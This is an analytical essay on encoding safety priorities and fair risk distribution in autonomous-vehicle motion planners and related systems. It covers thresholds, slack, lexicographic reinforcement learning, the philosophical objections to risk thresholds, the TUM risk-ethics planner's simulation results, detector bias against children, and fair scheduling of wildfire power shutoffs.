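Engineers who want a learning system to respect a cap often use a constrained Markov decision process. This caps only the average, so a shuttle can again choose between options at random. Suppose a shuttle may cause at most seven serious injuries per million trips, and must either pass the cyclist at speed (A) or wait behind (C). If it starts from the north depot, it meets the cyclist straight away and can use its whole allowance by passing at speed on two-thirds of its trips. If it starts from the south depot, it first has to cross a junction that causes five injuries per million trips whatever the shuttle does. That leaves an allowance of two per million for the encounter with the cyclist, so it passes at speed on only one trip in nine.

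As Shakerinava and colleagues point out, the best policy for a constrained process may have to choose actions at random and may depend on the starting state. The example shows both properties. A cyclist faces a risk of seven in a million from a northern shuttle and two in a million from a southern one, in the same street at the same moment. The junction adds the same risk whatever the shuttle does afterwards, so it should not affect how the shuttle passes a cyclist under the independence condition, which a cap on total risk violates.

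Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and suitable discounting, a decision process with strict (lexicographic) priorities always has a policy that never randomises and is best from every starting state. Replacing a strict priority with a cap avoids the ten-minute stop but loses that guarantee.

Capping the risk of each encounter instead of each trip would treat all cyclists alike. But it would not limit the number of encounters the shuttle has, and each one adds to the total risk.

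### Ignoring small differences

Another repair is to say that injury rates as close as 1 and 0.99 are as good as tied. Suppose the planner ignores any gap in injuries under 2 per million encounters and then prefers the quicker option. It has three options:

- **X**: 1 injury per million encounters and 30 seconds
- **Y**: 2.5 injuries and 20 seconds
- **Z**: 4 injuries and 10 seconds

Y beats X because their safety gap of 1.5 doesn't count and Y is quicker. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because their gap of 3 does count and X is safer. The rule is therefore not transitive. Each option loses to another, so the planner has no best choice, and if it compares them one pair at a time, the result depends on where it starts.

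Slack avoids the cycle by comparing every option with the safest one available. In the example, X is the safest, Y is within 2 of it and Z is not, so the planner rules out Z and takes Y, which is quicker than X. But if X is removed from the list, Y becomes the safest and Z is within 2 of it, so the planner takes Z. Removing an option the planner wouldn't have chosen leads it to choose a more dangerous one. If a planner generates a new list of trajectories ten times a second, the risk it accepts depends partly on which trajectories happen to be on the list.

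Rounding injuries to fixed levels, as some of the single-score methods do, avoids both faults because each option gets its level independently of the others. But it can separate nearly equal options that fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the levels are whole numbers, 1.49 and 1.51 injuries count as different, while 1.51 and 2.49 count as the same.

Slack still works in the shuttle's case. If the planner may accept 10% more injuries than the safest option, C qualifies with 1 against 0.99, ties with D on property and wins on delay. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use a traveller to distinguish slack from a threshold. Slack lets the traveller take up to 20% longer than the fastest possible trip, while a threshold requires arrival within 30 minutes. Because slack is measured from the best available option, the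 planner would accept a dangerous option on a street where even the safest one is dangerous, whereas a threshold would show that no option was acceptable.

In 2015, Wray and colleagues added slack to Markov decision processes, which model decisions made step by step. Tercan and Prabhu report that Wray's group proved their algorithm finds the desired policy if the designer chooses the slack suitably, but that suitable values are generally too tight to express what users want. Slack that looks harmless in one step can add up over a trip, as Skalse and colleagues' bound on the effect of their tolerance also shows. Later researchers ignored the limits on slack and lost the guarantee, but thought the algorithm could still be useful in practice.

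### Teaching software a threshold

Thresholds raise a different problem when software has to learn them. In Tercan and Prabhu's definition, every objective except the last has a threshold, and any value better than the threshold counts as equal to it. If no option reaches the threshold, the ordering still ranks the closest one first, whereas a hard cap would leave the planner with no allowed option.

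The standard method is thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. Q-learning estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Like Skalse and colleagues' simplest algorithm, the thresholded version filters actions one objective at a time, but it keeps those that reach a threshold instead of those close to the best. Ordinary Q-learning relies on an equation that links the value of an action to the values of the actions that can follow it. That equation does not hold with thresholds, so the usual proof that the method converges does not apply.

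Tercan and Prabhu use a small maze to show what can go wrong when reaching the goal takes priority over avoiding penalty squares. One route reaches the goal without crossing any penalty squares, but the algorithm cannot find it. If the goal and the threshold are both 100 and the software discounts future reward by 10% per step, the last move is worth 100, the one before it 90 and the one before that 81. Only the last move reaches the threshold, so everywhere else the software keeps maximizing its first objective and ignores the penalties. Without discounting, every move is worth 100 as long as the goal remains reachable, so every move meets the threshold and the software may never go there.

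Earlier work had found another failure when the first objective accumulates along the way, because the algorithm cannot take account of what it has already received. A shuttle with a risk limit for each trip would have the same problem if it kept comparing the risk still ahead with the full limit, without subtracting the risk it had already taken.

Tercan and Prabhu's own method adjusts the policy directly. It improves the most important objective that is still short of its threshold, moving only in directions that should not worsen the objectives above it, with an adjustable safety margin. They trained it ten times on each of two mazes. On the first, where avoiding penalties had priority, seven of the ten runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of test episodes. On the second, where reaching the goal had priority, only four did. The old algorithm fails completely in both settings, so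 the new method is an improvement, but both mazes were small grids with four possible moves.

### Acts that are each safe enough

Philosophers reached the same difficulties when they asked how an absolute duty such as "never kill an innocent person" applies when nobody knows whether an act would violate it. As Lee-Stronach sets out, Smith and Jackson (2006) considered three answers in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. The duty could forbid any act that might violate it, which rules out almost every act; only acts that are certain to violate it, which rules out almost none; or acts whose chance of violating it is above a threshold.

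Their objection to the threshold uses a case with two skiers, which Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* describes in detail. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. He believes that he ought to kill deliberate attackers to save others and must never kill an innocent person, but he can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing. Say the threshold is 5% and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. He ought to shoot the first skier, and he ought to shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8%, so he must not shoot both.

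In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extended the argument from absolute duties to every theory in which one good outranks any quantity of another. He argues that a threshold makes such a theory violate one of two principles. If the overriding reason is a reason against certain acts, the theory violates "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", the principle that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not the other takes place, doing both is permissible. If it is a reason in favour of certain acts, the theory violates the corresponding principle for wrong acts, "Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right". Criminal courts are one of his examples of the first kind. If a court may convict on anything short of certainty, it will almost certainly punish innocent people over many trials, and a legislator who sets up the courts knows this.

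The operator of a vehicle fleet is in the same position as the legislator. Waiting behind the cyclist carries a one-in-a-million risk of serious injury, which would fall within almost any limit for a single encounter. Over a million such encounters, the chance of at least one serious injury is about 63%. A rule that applied the same limit to each encounter and to the whole service would therefore allow every encounter but prohibit the service.

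### Whose risk counts towards the limit?

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends the threshold by arguing that if the duty rests on what an individual is entitled to object to, each skier can object only to his own 4% chance of dying innocent. Nobody faces the combined 7.8% risk, so the marksman may shoot both. For vehicles, this suggests limiting the risk to each person on the road. A cyclist could demand that the shuttle keep her own risk low, but could not add other people's risks to hers.

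This is a promising way to set a limit, but we still have to decide which risks to add up. Lee-Stronach replies with the case of a patient who needs three drugs, whose risks of harm are each below the threshold but together exceed it. All the risk falls on one person, so the individualist defence doesn't help. A commuter whom the shuttle passes at speed 500 times a year is in the same position. If the limit is one in 1,000, each pass is allowed because its risk is one in 100,000, but a year of passes is forbidden because their combined risk is about one in 200.

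Lee-Stronach also describes Patrick Hawley's defence, in which the decision-maker first eliminates every option above the threshold, then chooses among the rest by some other rule. If treating two patients would exceed the threshold in total, the doctor treats only one. The instructions no longer conflict, but one patient goes untreated only because there was another patient.

Tarsney would judge each choice separately and let the verdict on a combination follow from the verdicts on its parts. He applies this even if the marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet, because the marksman still makes a separate decision about each skier. But if the marksman can only shoot both or neither, he faces a single choice whose 7.8% risk exceeds the threshold, so he may not shoot. Tarsney accepts that this is extremely counterintuitive, since the deaths and rescues are the same in both cases. Similarly,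 a car that could decide separately how close to pass each of two cyclists might be allowed to endanger both, but it would not be allowed to make a single swerve with the same risks.

Tarsney also tries to answer the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. He requires only that nobody choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose someone may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, but would rather go to a game. Keeping a promise is the best possible outcome, breaking one is the worst, and without a promise the game is better than painting. If the chance of a promise is 50% or more, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level, so the principle rules out going to the game. Below 50%, it rules out neither option. The threshold follows from the argument, but it is far too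 lax for serious harm. Tarsney agrees that a judge should not disregard a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent. He treats 50% as a bound and leaves room for stricter principles, which would need some other justification.

### Leaving out improbable events

In defending strict priorities, Lee-Stronach gives the example of an official who is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for autonomous vehicles and ranks pedestrian safety strictly above passengers' enjoyment. If she raises the limit, there is a 0.1% chance that pedestrians will be careless, with a harm of 1,000 on an arbitrary scale. If she keeps it, the chance of carelessness is 45%, but the harm is only 2. The expected harm is 1 if she raises the limit and 0.9 if she keeps it, so she has to keep it. Critics of strict priorities object that a very improbable event has determined her decision.

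He proposes ignoring any possibility that is much less likely than the most likely alternative. In the example, that means odds below 1 to 99, so the official ignores the 0.1% chance. The expected harm of raising the limit is then 0, and she raises it.

A cut-off of 1 to 99 would be disastrous for a vehicle. Even the shuttle's most dangerous option injures someone only once in 100,000 encounters, so the planner would ignore every injury risk in the table and pass at speed. Lee-Stronach would vary the cut-off with the stakes, the evidence and the time available, choosing the one that would do best if followed as a rule. But this justifies ignoring small chances only because people have limited time and attention, and he concedes that the problem returns for an agent that can handle tiny probabilities. A planner can, since it multiplies by 0.00001 as easily as by 0.5.

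Whether a possibility falls below the cut-off also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, a weakness that Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls partition sensitivity. Carelessness on weekdays and carelessness at weekends may each be too improbable to count, even though carelessness at some time in the week is probable enough. Lee-Stronach replies that the moral theory must first specify whether risks to particular groups or the total risk matters. For example, if children are out mostly at weekends, the weekend deserves separate attention.

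### A ceiling on the lesser good

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) instead used orthodox expected utility with all four conditions intact. Lee-Stronach's thesis illustrates this approach with two charities. Saving a life is worth 10 units. Each headache cured adds less value than the one before, and the total never reaches 10. Saving a life for certain is therefore better than curing any number of headaches. But a 1% chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1, so a donation that cures enough headaches to be worth 5 is better.

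Capping the value of property below that of a life fits the scanner case better than any of the other repairs. A certain death then outweighs any amount of property damage, so the priority holds between certain outcomes. Risks can still be traded off, and a one-in-a-billion chance of death does not outweigh the loss of a $2 million machine. The designer still has to choose the cap and how quickly the value of property approaches it as the amount at stake grows. Those choices determine how much risk to life the system accepts to protect a given amount of property.

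Lee-Stronach found that the problem of adding up also arises here. Suppose the donor has cured many headaches and then receives a second, equal sum. If the earlier cures count, further ones are worth only 0.001, and the money should go to the 1% chance of saving a life. If they don't count, the money should again go to curing headaches. The theory needs an account of whether to judge acts separately or together.

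The shuttle needs one too. Suppose avoiding a serious injury is worth 10, and avoiding any amount of delay is worth less than 10. Over a million encounters, D avoids 0.01 injuries on average, which is worth 0.1. If avoiding 158,000 hours of delay is worth more than that, the shuttle should wait behind the cyclist. Over 200 million encounters, D avoids two injuries on average, which is worth 20. Avoiding the delay is still worth less than 10, however long it is, so the shuttle should stop until the street is empty.

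One company's software makes all of those decisions, which is a reason to judge them together, but doing so brings back the ten-minute stop. Judging each encounter separately avoids that stop. But the delay in a single encounter is so far below the ceiling that the curve is almost straight, so the rule trades seconds against risk at a nearly constant rate, as a weighted sum does.

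## What does a fair distribution of risk mean?

The cyclist bears nearly all the danger, but the shuttle's injury totals don't show this. To judge whether that distribution is fair, a planner needs a separate risk figure for each person and a rule for comparing those figures.

Suppose the controller can choose how a cyclist and a vehicle occupant share the risk, measured in serious injuries per million encounters. Each pair below lists the cyclist's risk first, and Rᵢ is the risk to person i.

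| Rule | What it minimises | 3 and 0, or 2 and 2? | 3 and 1, or 3 and 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total risk | Σ Rᵢ | 3 and 0 (3 against 4) | 3 and 1 (4 against 6) |
| Least risk for the worst-off | max Rᵢ | 2 and 2 (2 against 3) | Tie (3 against 3) |
| Equal risk | Σ \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| over all pairs | 2 and 2 (0 against 3) | 3 and 3 (0 against 2) |

Moving from 3 and 0 to 2 and 2 lowers the cyclist's risk from 3 to 2 and raises the occupant's from 0 to 2, which adds one serious injury per million encounters. Someone might still favour it because the occupant chose the ride and benefits from it, whereas the cyclist happened to be there. But none of the three rules takes benefits into account. If the occupant's risk were 3 and the cyclist's 0, the worst-off and equal-risk rules would raise the cyclist's risk to 2 to reduce the occupant's.

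In the last column, the cyclist's risk stays at 3 while the occupant's rises from 1 to 3. A vehicle could cause this by driving closer to a concrete barrier on its own side. Nobody is safer, yet the equal-risk rule ranks the result higher. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Egalitarians usually answer that equality is one value among several, so equal risks of 3 can be better in one respect and still worse overall. Critics reply that a change isn't better in any respect if it helps nobody.

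The worst-off rule avoids levelling down if it breaks ties by comparing the risk to the next-worst-off person. But it ignores how many other people face more risk as a result. It would lower one cyclist's risk from 3 to 2.9 even if that raised the risk to each of thirty bus passengers from 0 to 2.8, increasing the total risk from 3 to 86.9.

### How the Munich planner estimates risk

The planner that Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) combines versions of all three rules. To estimate risk before distributing it, the planner uses a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path and a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around it. The planner uses this spread to compute a collision probability p for each moment.

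The expected harm H depends on the change of speed that the collision would force on each party. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral thesis, gives the formula for a collision at any angle α:

Δv for party A = (mass of B) / (mass of A + mass of B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

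If two equally heavy cars are both travelling at 10 metres per second, each car's velocity changes by 10 metres per second in a head-on collision and by about 7 in a right-angle collision. The constants come from US crash records. One curve applies to people inside vehicles and a steeper one to pedestrians and cyclists, and c_area adjusts the first curve according to which part of the vehicle is hit.

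In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side appear more harmful than impacts on the other side because the driver's seat is always occupied. Geisslinger made the curve symmetrical so that the planner wouldn't treat passengers as less easily injured than drivers. But the formula has no input for the number of people in a vehicle, so a full bus counts once, like a car with only a driver.

The risk to a road user at any moment is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. Collision probabilities at successive moments aren't independent, so Geisslinger and colleagues take the highest risk at any moment as the risk of the whole trajectory. A vehicle that drives close beside a cyclist for two seconds is therefore assigned the same risk as one that comes equally close for an instant.

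### A limit on acceptable risk

The planner gives a lower validity level to any trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. If no trajectory passes this and every other test, such as whether the vehicle can physically follow the path, the planner chooses the one with the lowest risk penalty, regardless of time and comfort.

Geisslinger illustrates the limit with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighs the penalty for risk. With a limit of one in ten million, every overtaking trajectory exceeds the limit, so the car stays behind the scooter without needing a rule about overtaking or safe distances. But the planner has to look far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second instead of two, it could start to overtake before its estimates included the danger.

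The preprint connects this limit to the public question of how much risk a society will accept in exchange for mobility. Speed limits already imply an answer, but the planner needs a number, which Geisslinger and colleagues did not specify.

### Four terms for sharing out risk

Among the trajectories that pass, the planner shares out risk through a weighted sum of four terms. For n road users,

J = w_B × (average risk) + w_E × (average gap between pairs) + w_M × (greatest harm)^γ − (w_B / n) × Σ rᵢRᵢ

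The average-risk term, called the Bayes principle, favours the lowest total risk. The gap term is the equal-risk rule. The last term is a discount for responsibility, explained below.

The greatest-harm term, which Geisslinger and colleagues call maximin, resembles the worst-off rule but ignores probability. It measures the most severe injury that a trajectory could cause to anyone, and the exponent γ keeps it from dominating the other terms. In one of Geisslinger's examples, two people can either suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5 for certain or each face a 50% chance of a harm of 1. The second option has a lower total risk (1.0 versus 1.1) and distributes it equally, but the greatest-harm term still favors the first because its greatest harm is 0.6 rather than 1.

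Geisslinger gives a similar example against equality. In the first option, two people are both certain to suffer the greatest possible harm. In the second, one of them has a 10% chance of slight harm and the other is safe. Judged by equality alone, the first option is better. Geisslinger concludes that no single principle is enough and that the terms should limit one another.

Whether the planner levels down depends on the weights. Take the choice between risks of 3 and 1 and risks of 3 and 3 again, and suppose the greatest possible harm is the same in both, so it can be left out. With equal weights of one-third, as in the preprint's simulations, 3 and 1 scores (2 + 2)/3 = 1.33 and 3 and 3 scores (3 + 0)/3 = 1. The planner picks the lower score, so it would level down. In his thesis, Geisslinger used weights from a survey: 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for greatest harm.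 With these, 3 and 1 scores 1.30 and 3 and 3 scores 1.59, so the planner would not raise the occupant's risk.

The same calculation works for any number of road users. Raising the safest person's risk by one unit adds w_B/n to the cost by raising the average and removes 2w_E/n by narrowing the gaps. Leveling down therefore increases the total cost as long as the weight on equality is less than half the weight on average risk.

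Measuring the gaps in risk is further complicated because the planner estimates only collisions that involve its own vehicle. That vehicle therefore always seems to face more risk than anyone else, and an equality rule would compensate by shifting danger onto the others. Geisslinger avoids this by comparing the risks one collision at a time, without first adding up the vehicle's own.

### A discount for responsibility

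The number rᵢ, from 0 up to just below 1, measures how responsible road user i is for a possible collision. When the average includes this discount, each person's risk is multiplied by (1 − rᵢ), so the risk to a pedestrian with r = 0.5 has half the usual weight.

To assign responsibility, the planner computes the area that each road user could physically and legally reach at each moment. A cyclist is responsible for a possible collision only if it lies outside the cyclist's area, because the cyclist would have to break a rule to get there. Drivers of motor vehicles also always carry a small responsibility, which depends on the vehicle's mass, because they bring most of the danger onto the road.

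One equation in the preprint subtracts the average-risk term from itself, which must be a misprint, since the two would cancel out. The thesis instead subtracts the responsibility term, divided by the number of road users. Without that division, the planner could score better by putting the responsible person in more danger. With five road users, for example, each person's risk has a weight of one-fifth in the average, and subtracting an undivided 0.3 would leave a weight of −0.1. Geisslinger writes that punishing people is not the aim and that the corrected formula rules this out.

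It does so for the average and the discount together, but the equality term can bring the problem back. With the survey weights, if the safest person in the scene has an r above about 0.55, endangering that person would improve the planner's score, because narrowing the gap counts for more than the discounted risk. That person could be a jaywalker, for example. A designer could prevent this by applying the discount in both terms or by capping r.

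Two arguments support giving less weight to the risks faced by people who break traffic rules. Traffic rules work because people can rely on others to follow them, so it seems unfair to shift risk from a rule-breaker onto someone who relied on the rules. And if pedestrians learn that automated vehicles always stop, some may step out in front of them on purpose.

However, the planner detects only that somebody broke a rule, not why. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the difference between a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly and one who is running for his life. Another driver may seem to swerve illegally while avoiding a vehicle that the planner's sensors can't detect. And because the planner leaves out age, it applies the same discount to a six-year-old who chases a ball as to an adult. That is hard to accept. Excluding personal traits prevents the planner from valuing a child's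 life above an adult's, but it also prevents the planner from making an exception for a child who breaks a rule.

### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger tested the planner in 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection that includes recorded traffic and hand-made critical situations. He ran it with each principle alone, with the three weighted principles combined, with a selfish rule that counted only the vehicle's own risk, and with no risk term. The figures below add up the harm from every simulated collision. Since harm is a probability of serious injury, a total of 15 means roughly 15 expected serious injuries. The thesis gives one total for everyone outside the vehicle and another for the pedestrians and cyclists among them. The column for other road users is the difference between the two.

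| Planner | Own vehicle | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least average risk | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equal risk | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Least greatest harm | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Three principles combined | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

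Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 1.91, or 56%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm to the automated vehicle, but harm there rose by only 0.51. Harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice as much, and they, like the cyclists, had not chosen to ride in an automated vehicle.

Most of the protection for pedestrians and cyclists came from counting everybody's risk. The planner that minimised average risk did almost as well for them as the combined planner (1.58 against 1.50) and caused less harm to everyone else. Total harm was 2% higher under the combined planner. This increase is a "price of fairness", the extra total harm that a fairness rule adds to the lowest total available.

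A planner that considered only equality caused 36% more total harm than the planner that minimised average risk. It reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 0.69, but raised harm to other road users by 0.61 and to its own vehicle by 5.42, which is very close to levelling down. The greatest-harm rule did even worse, raising total harm by 87% and harming every group more. Although it is meant to protect the worst-off, it tripled the harm to pedestrians and cyclists, presumably because it gave up protection against likely injuries to avoid severe but improbable ones.

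These numbers are good evidence that the principles produce different driving, but weak evidence of how much harm each would cause on real roads. Geisslinger notes that the hand-made scenarios are deliberately hard. In a 2023 competition on CommonRoad scenarios, the winning planners solved 36% to 50%. The other vehicles follow fixed tracks, so they will drive into the back of a car that slows down. There were also so few collisions that one accident could account for a difference such as 1.58 versus 1.50.

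The fixed traffic also distorts the test of the risk limit. Adding a limit of one in 1,000 to the combined planner lowered its total harm from 15.21 to 14.13, and a limit of one in 100,000 lowered it to 12.00. At one in a million, harm rose to 12.73. On a real road, a stricter limit would normally make the vehicle drive more slowly and gently, but in the simulation slowing down may cause a crash. The limit reduced total harm but did not much change how it was divided among the groups, so a designer who wants a different distribution has to change the other terms.

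### What the tests left out

Geisslinger didn't test the responsibility discount, because the other traffic followed fixed tracks and only the automated vehicle could avoid a collision. He also left comfort out of the evaluation. The planner accounts for uncertainty about where others will go, but not about whether the sensors have located them correctly. Its bell-shaped predictions also assign some probability to places where a vehicle cannot drive, so it underestimates the likelihood of collisions on the road.

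Computing time may be easier to deal with. Estimating risk and responsibility added 145% to the time per trajectory in an unoptimised prototype, but the fairness terms accounted for only about a thousandth of that increase. About 62% of the increase came from calculating collision probabilities and harm, which a planner needs under any rule that takes risk into account, and another 24% from checking for collisions with fixed obstacles such as road boundaries. TUM (2023) announced that it would test the software on the street with its research vehicle, EDGAR. Geisslinger's thesis, submitted that October, still lists these tests as future work.

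### Do the principles belong together?

Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the planner in 2023. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the objections in the debate are that the planner takes some established ethical principles out of context, and that these principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

The complaint about context is clearest for maximin. Geisslinger traces it to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what basic institutions people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Those institutions shape people's whole lives, and someone who does badly under them has no other society to fall back on. A single manoeuvre lasts a few seconds, and the person worst off in it may be the safest in the next. Rawls's reasons for putting the worst-off first therefore don't obviously apply to manoeuvres. His principle also does not require ignoring the probability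 of a crash.

The conflict between the principles is less damaging, because Geisslinger's own examples rely on it. If the principles always agreed, one would be enough. In some of his scenarios, two principles led to trajectories that were more than ten metres apart after two seconds. But a weighted sum settles each conflict by fixing how much of one principle can be traded for another, and the rate between total risk and equality needs its own justification. Geisslinger relies on the survey for this, and describes the result as a compromise rather than a consensus.

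In *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024) later worked on translating ethical requirements into system requirements and listed value-laden terms that still need technical definitions. "Fair" is a good candidate for that list, since three precise definitions of it gave total harms of 14.90, 20.24 and 27.91 in the same scenarios.

### Risk as the other driver sees it

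Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to its own vehicle, so risks it calculates as equal may be unequal for a driver who has that vehicle in their blind spot.

The planner can minimise any one of three costs, added to penalties for leaving the planned path or speed. The egoistic cost is the average risk of a collision with each of the other road users, from the automated vehicle's viewpoint. The altruistic cost is the average risk of the same collisions from the other road users' viewpoints, and the collective cost is the mean of the two. The planner assumes that other road users expect the vehicle to follow its actual plan, with low, moderate or high uncertainty. The altruistic and collective costs are each tested at all three levels and the egoistic cost once, which gives seven versions of each of the 683 scenarios,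 or 4,781 simulations.

At one junction, the egoistic planner turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the altruistic and collective planners stopped to let it pass. Overall, switching from the egoistic to the collective planner raised the automated vehicle's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered every other road user's risk by 8.4% to 22.3%. The collective planner lost little speed, covering about 1% less distance than the egoistic one at the junctions and slightly more when it merged among drivers who could predict it well.

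Compared with the collective planner, full altruism put the automated vehicle at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer. Both parties are in the same collision, so a vehicle that neglects its own safety also reduces the other party's.

The collective cost is a total-risk rule that includes a second viewpoint. It has no equality term and doesn't favour the worst-off. The fairer result comes from counting risks that the egoistic planner left out. Geisslinger's results are consistent with this.

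The averages mostly describe one situation, because 547 of the 683 scenarios are hand-made T-junctions. The planner's simplified treatment of speed also narrows the difference between the viewpoints, and Tolksdorf and colleagues expect a better measure of severity to widen it. The larger obstacle is that a vehicle on the road would need to estimate what a particular driver has noticed, and the methods for doing that are at an early stage.

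### Claims instead of totals

Another way to be fair is to compare individuals' claims without adding their risks together. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for unavoidable collisions and calls it Ethical Valence Theory. In this theory, every road user has a claim on the vehicle not to be harmed, and the vehicle acts on the strongest claim. A claim gets stronger as the likely injury gets worse, so a pedestrian's claim usually outweighs a passenger's.

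Suppose one manoeuvre would seriously injure a cyclist and another would slightly injure each of five people in a van. A planner that minimises total harm may injure the cyclist, because five slight injuries can add up to more harm than one serious injury. Under Ethical Valence Theory, no one in the van has a claim as strong as the cyclist's, so the vehicle protects the cyclist however many people the van holds. This matches the common view that preventing many slight injuries doesn't justify causing a serious one. The theory is less attractive when the injuries are nearly equal, because it would then let fifty people be injured to spare one person a slightly worse injury.

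Evans and colleagues also write that the vehicle should satisfy as many claims as possible, in proportion to their strength. This is in tension with their refusal to add claims up, since maximizing the number of claims satisfied in some sense means counting people.

In addition to the strength of their claim, each road user has a valence, a weight that depends on the person's category. Designers choose the categories and can use them to reflect public expectations. The theory allows a vehicle to give its own passengers some priority, as a parent might, provided their interest is one factor among others. Evans and colleagues worry that people would reject a car that treated its owner's family exactly like strangers, and that the safety benefits of automated driving would then be lost.

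Age or profession could serve as a valence in principle, but Evans and colleagues note that the German ethics commission on automated driving forbids distinctions by personal features. That leaves little more than types of road user, such as cyclist and pedestrian. Priority for passengers is harder to defend than Evans and colleagues suggest. A parent who protects her own child acts from a relationship that bystanders also have with their children. A manufacturer that sells the same protection to every customer moves risk onto people who didn't buy a car, such as cyclists, for the sake of other people's families.

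The theory explicitly leaves the choice of moral principle to the vehicle's designers. The vehicle applies that principle on the road without weighing it against others. An accident investigator could read off the categories and weights, but they wouldn't show whether the designers chose them fairly.

### People whom the software fails to detect

All of these rules apply only to people the software has detected. The planner has no Rᵢ for a pedestrian the detector misses, so it cannot take that person's risk into account. If detectors miss some groups more often than others, the vehicle distributes risk unequally, however fair its formula is.

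A planner that treats every detected person identically can still expose one group to much more risk than another if the detector misses that group more often. Suppose, with made-up figures, that detected pedestrians face a risk of 1 in a million and undetected ones 100 in a million. If the detector misses 2% of adults and 6% of children, the average risk is about 3 in a million for adults and 7 in a million for children.

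Researchers first raised concerns about skin tone. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, found that standard detectors were less precise for pedestrians with darker skin in images from a driving dataset, and that neither time of day nor partly hidden pedestrians explained the gap. Later work found a bigger problem with age. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. An earlier version of that study also stressed a 7.5-point gap by skin tone, but the later version emphasizes age.

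Part of the gap may arise because children are smaller and fill fewer pixels in an image, but that doesn't make it fairer to them. These tests used research detectors on single camera images, though. A robotaxi that tracks people over time and also uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may miss far fewer people of any age, and the size of its gap could be quite different.

Geisslinger leaves this kind of bias for the perception software to handle. He suggests that unfamiliar cases may at least make the planner's predictions more uncertain, which the planner can take into account. That could help a child whose movements are hard to predict, but only if the detector has found the child.

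A planner that ignores age and skin tone can therefore still treat people unequally, and engineers need those labels in their test data to find the gap in miss rates. If they aim only to equalise the rates, they could do it by making the detector worse at spotting adults, which is levelling down again. Aiming to lower the highest miss rate avoids this.

### Sharing out power cuts

Power lines can start wildfires in dry, windy weather. To prevent this, utilities in California and elsewhere switch off the most dangerous lines, which is called a public safety power shutoff. The shutoffs protect lives and homes, but people lose refrigeration, the use of medical equipment, and income, and the same communities may lose power repeatedly in one fire season.

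In *Sharing the Load*, Kody, West and Molzahn (2022) noticed that switching off many different combinations of power lines reduces wildfire risk by about the same amount but cuts off different communities. An operator who always picks the combination with the smallest total outage may keep cutting off the same town. Their optimisation balances wildfire risk, the total amount of power cut and fairness between communities. It runs on a rolling basis because the operator knows who has already lost power but has forecasts only for the next few days. They simulated the 2021 fire season on a test network in the southwestern United States, with real Californian demand and fire-risk forecasts, and got much fairer outcomes with limited effects on the system as a whole.

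A simple version of such a problem is

minimise (energy cut off) + λ × (burden so far on the worst-hit community), with ignition risk below a limit

where λ sets how much extra outage the operator will accept to relieve that community. With λ at zero, past outages make no difference.

In a hypothetical season with ten windy days, the operator can meet the limit each day by cutting the line to either a ridge town of 1,000 homes, which loses 20 MWh, or a valley town of 5,000 homes, which loses 25 MWh.

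| Days off (ridge, valley) | Energy lost by each town | Total | Average loss per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 200 and 0 MWh | 200 MWh | 200 and 0 kWh |
| 6 and 4 | 120 and 100 MWh | 220 MWh | 120 and 20 kWh |
| 2 and 8 | 40 and 200 MWh | 240 MWh | 40 and 40 kWh |

Cutting the ridge line loses less energy on each of the ten days, but cutting it every day leaves one town without power ten times. If fairness means similar losses for each town, the operator should cut the ridge line on six days and the other line on four, which loses 10% more energy than cutting the ridge line every day. If it means similar losses for each home, the operator should cut the ridge line on two days and the other on eight, which loses 20% more. The worst-off and equal-risk rules give the same schedule in both cases, so choosing between them matters less here than choosing whether to compare towns or homes.

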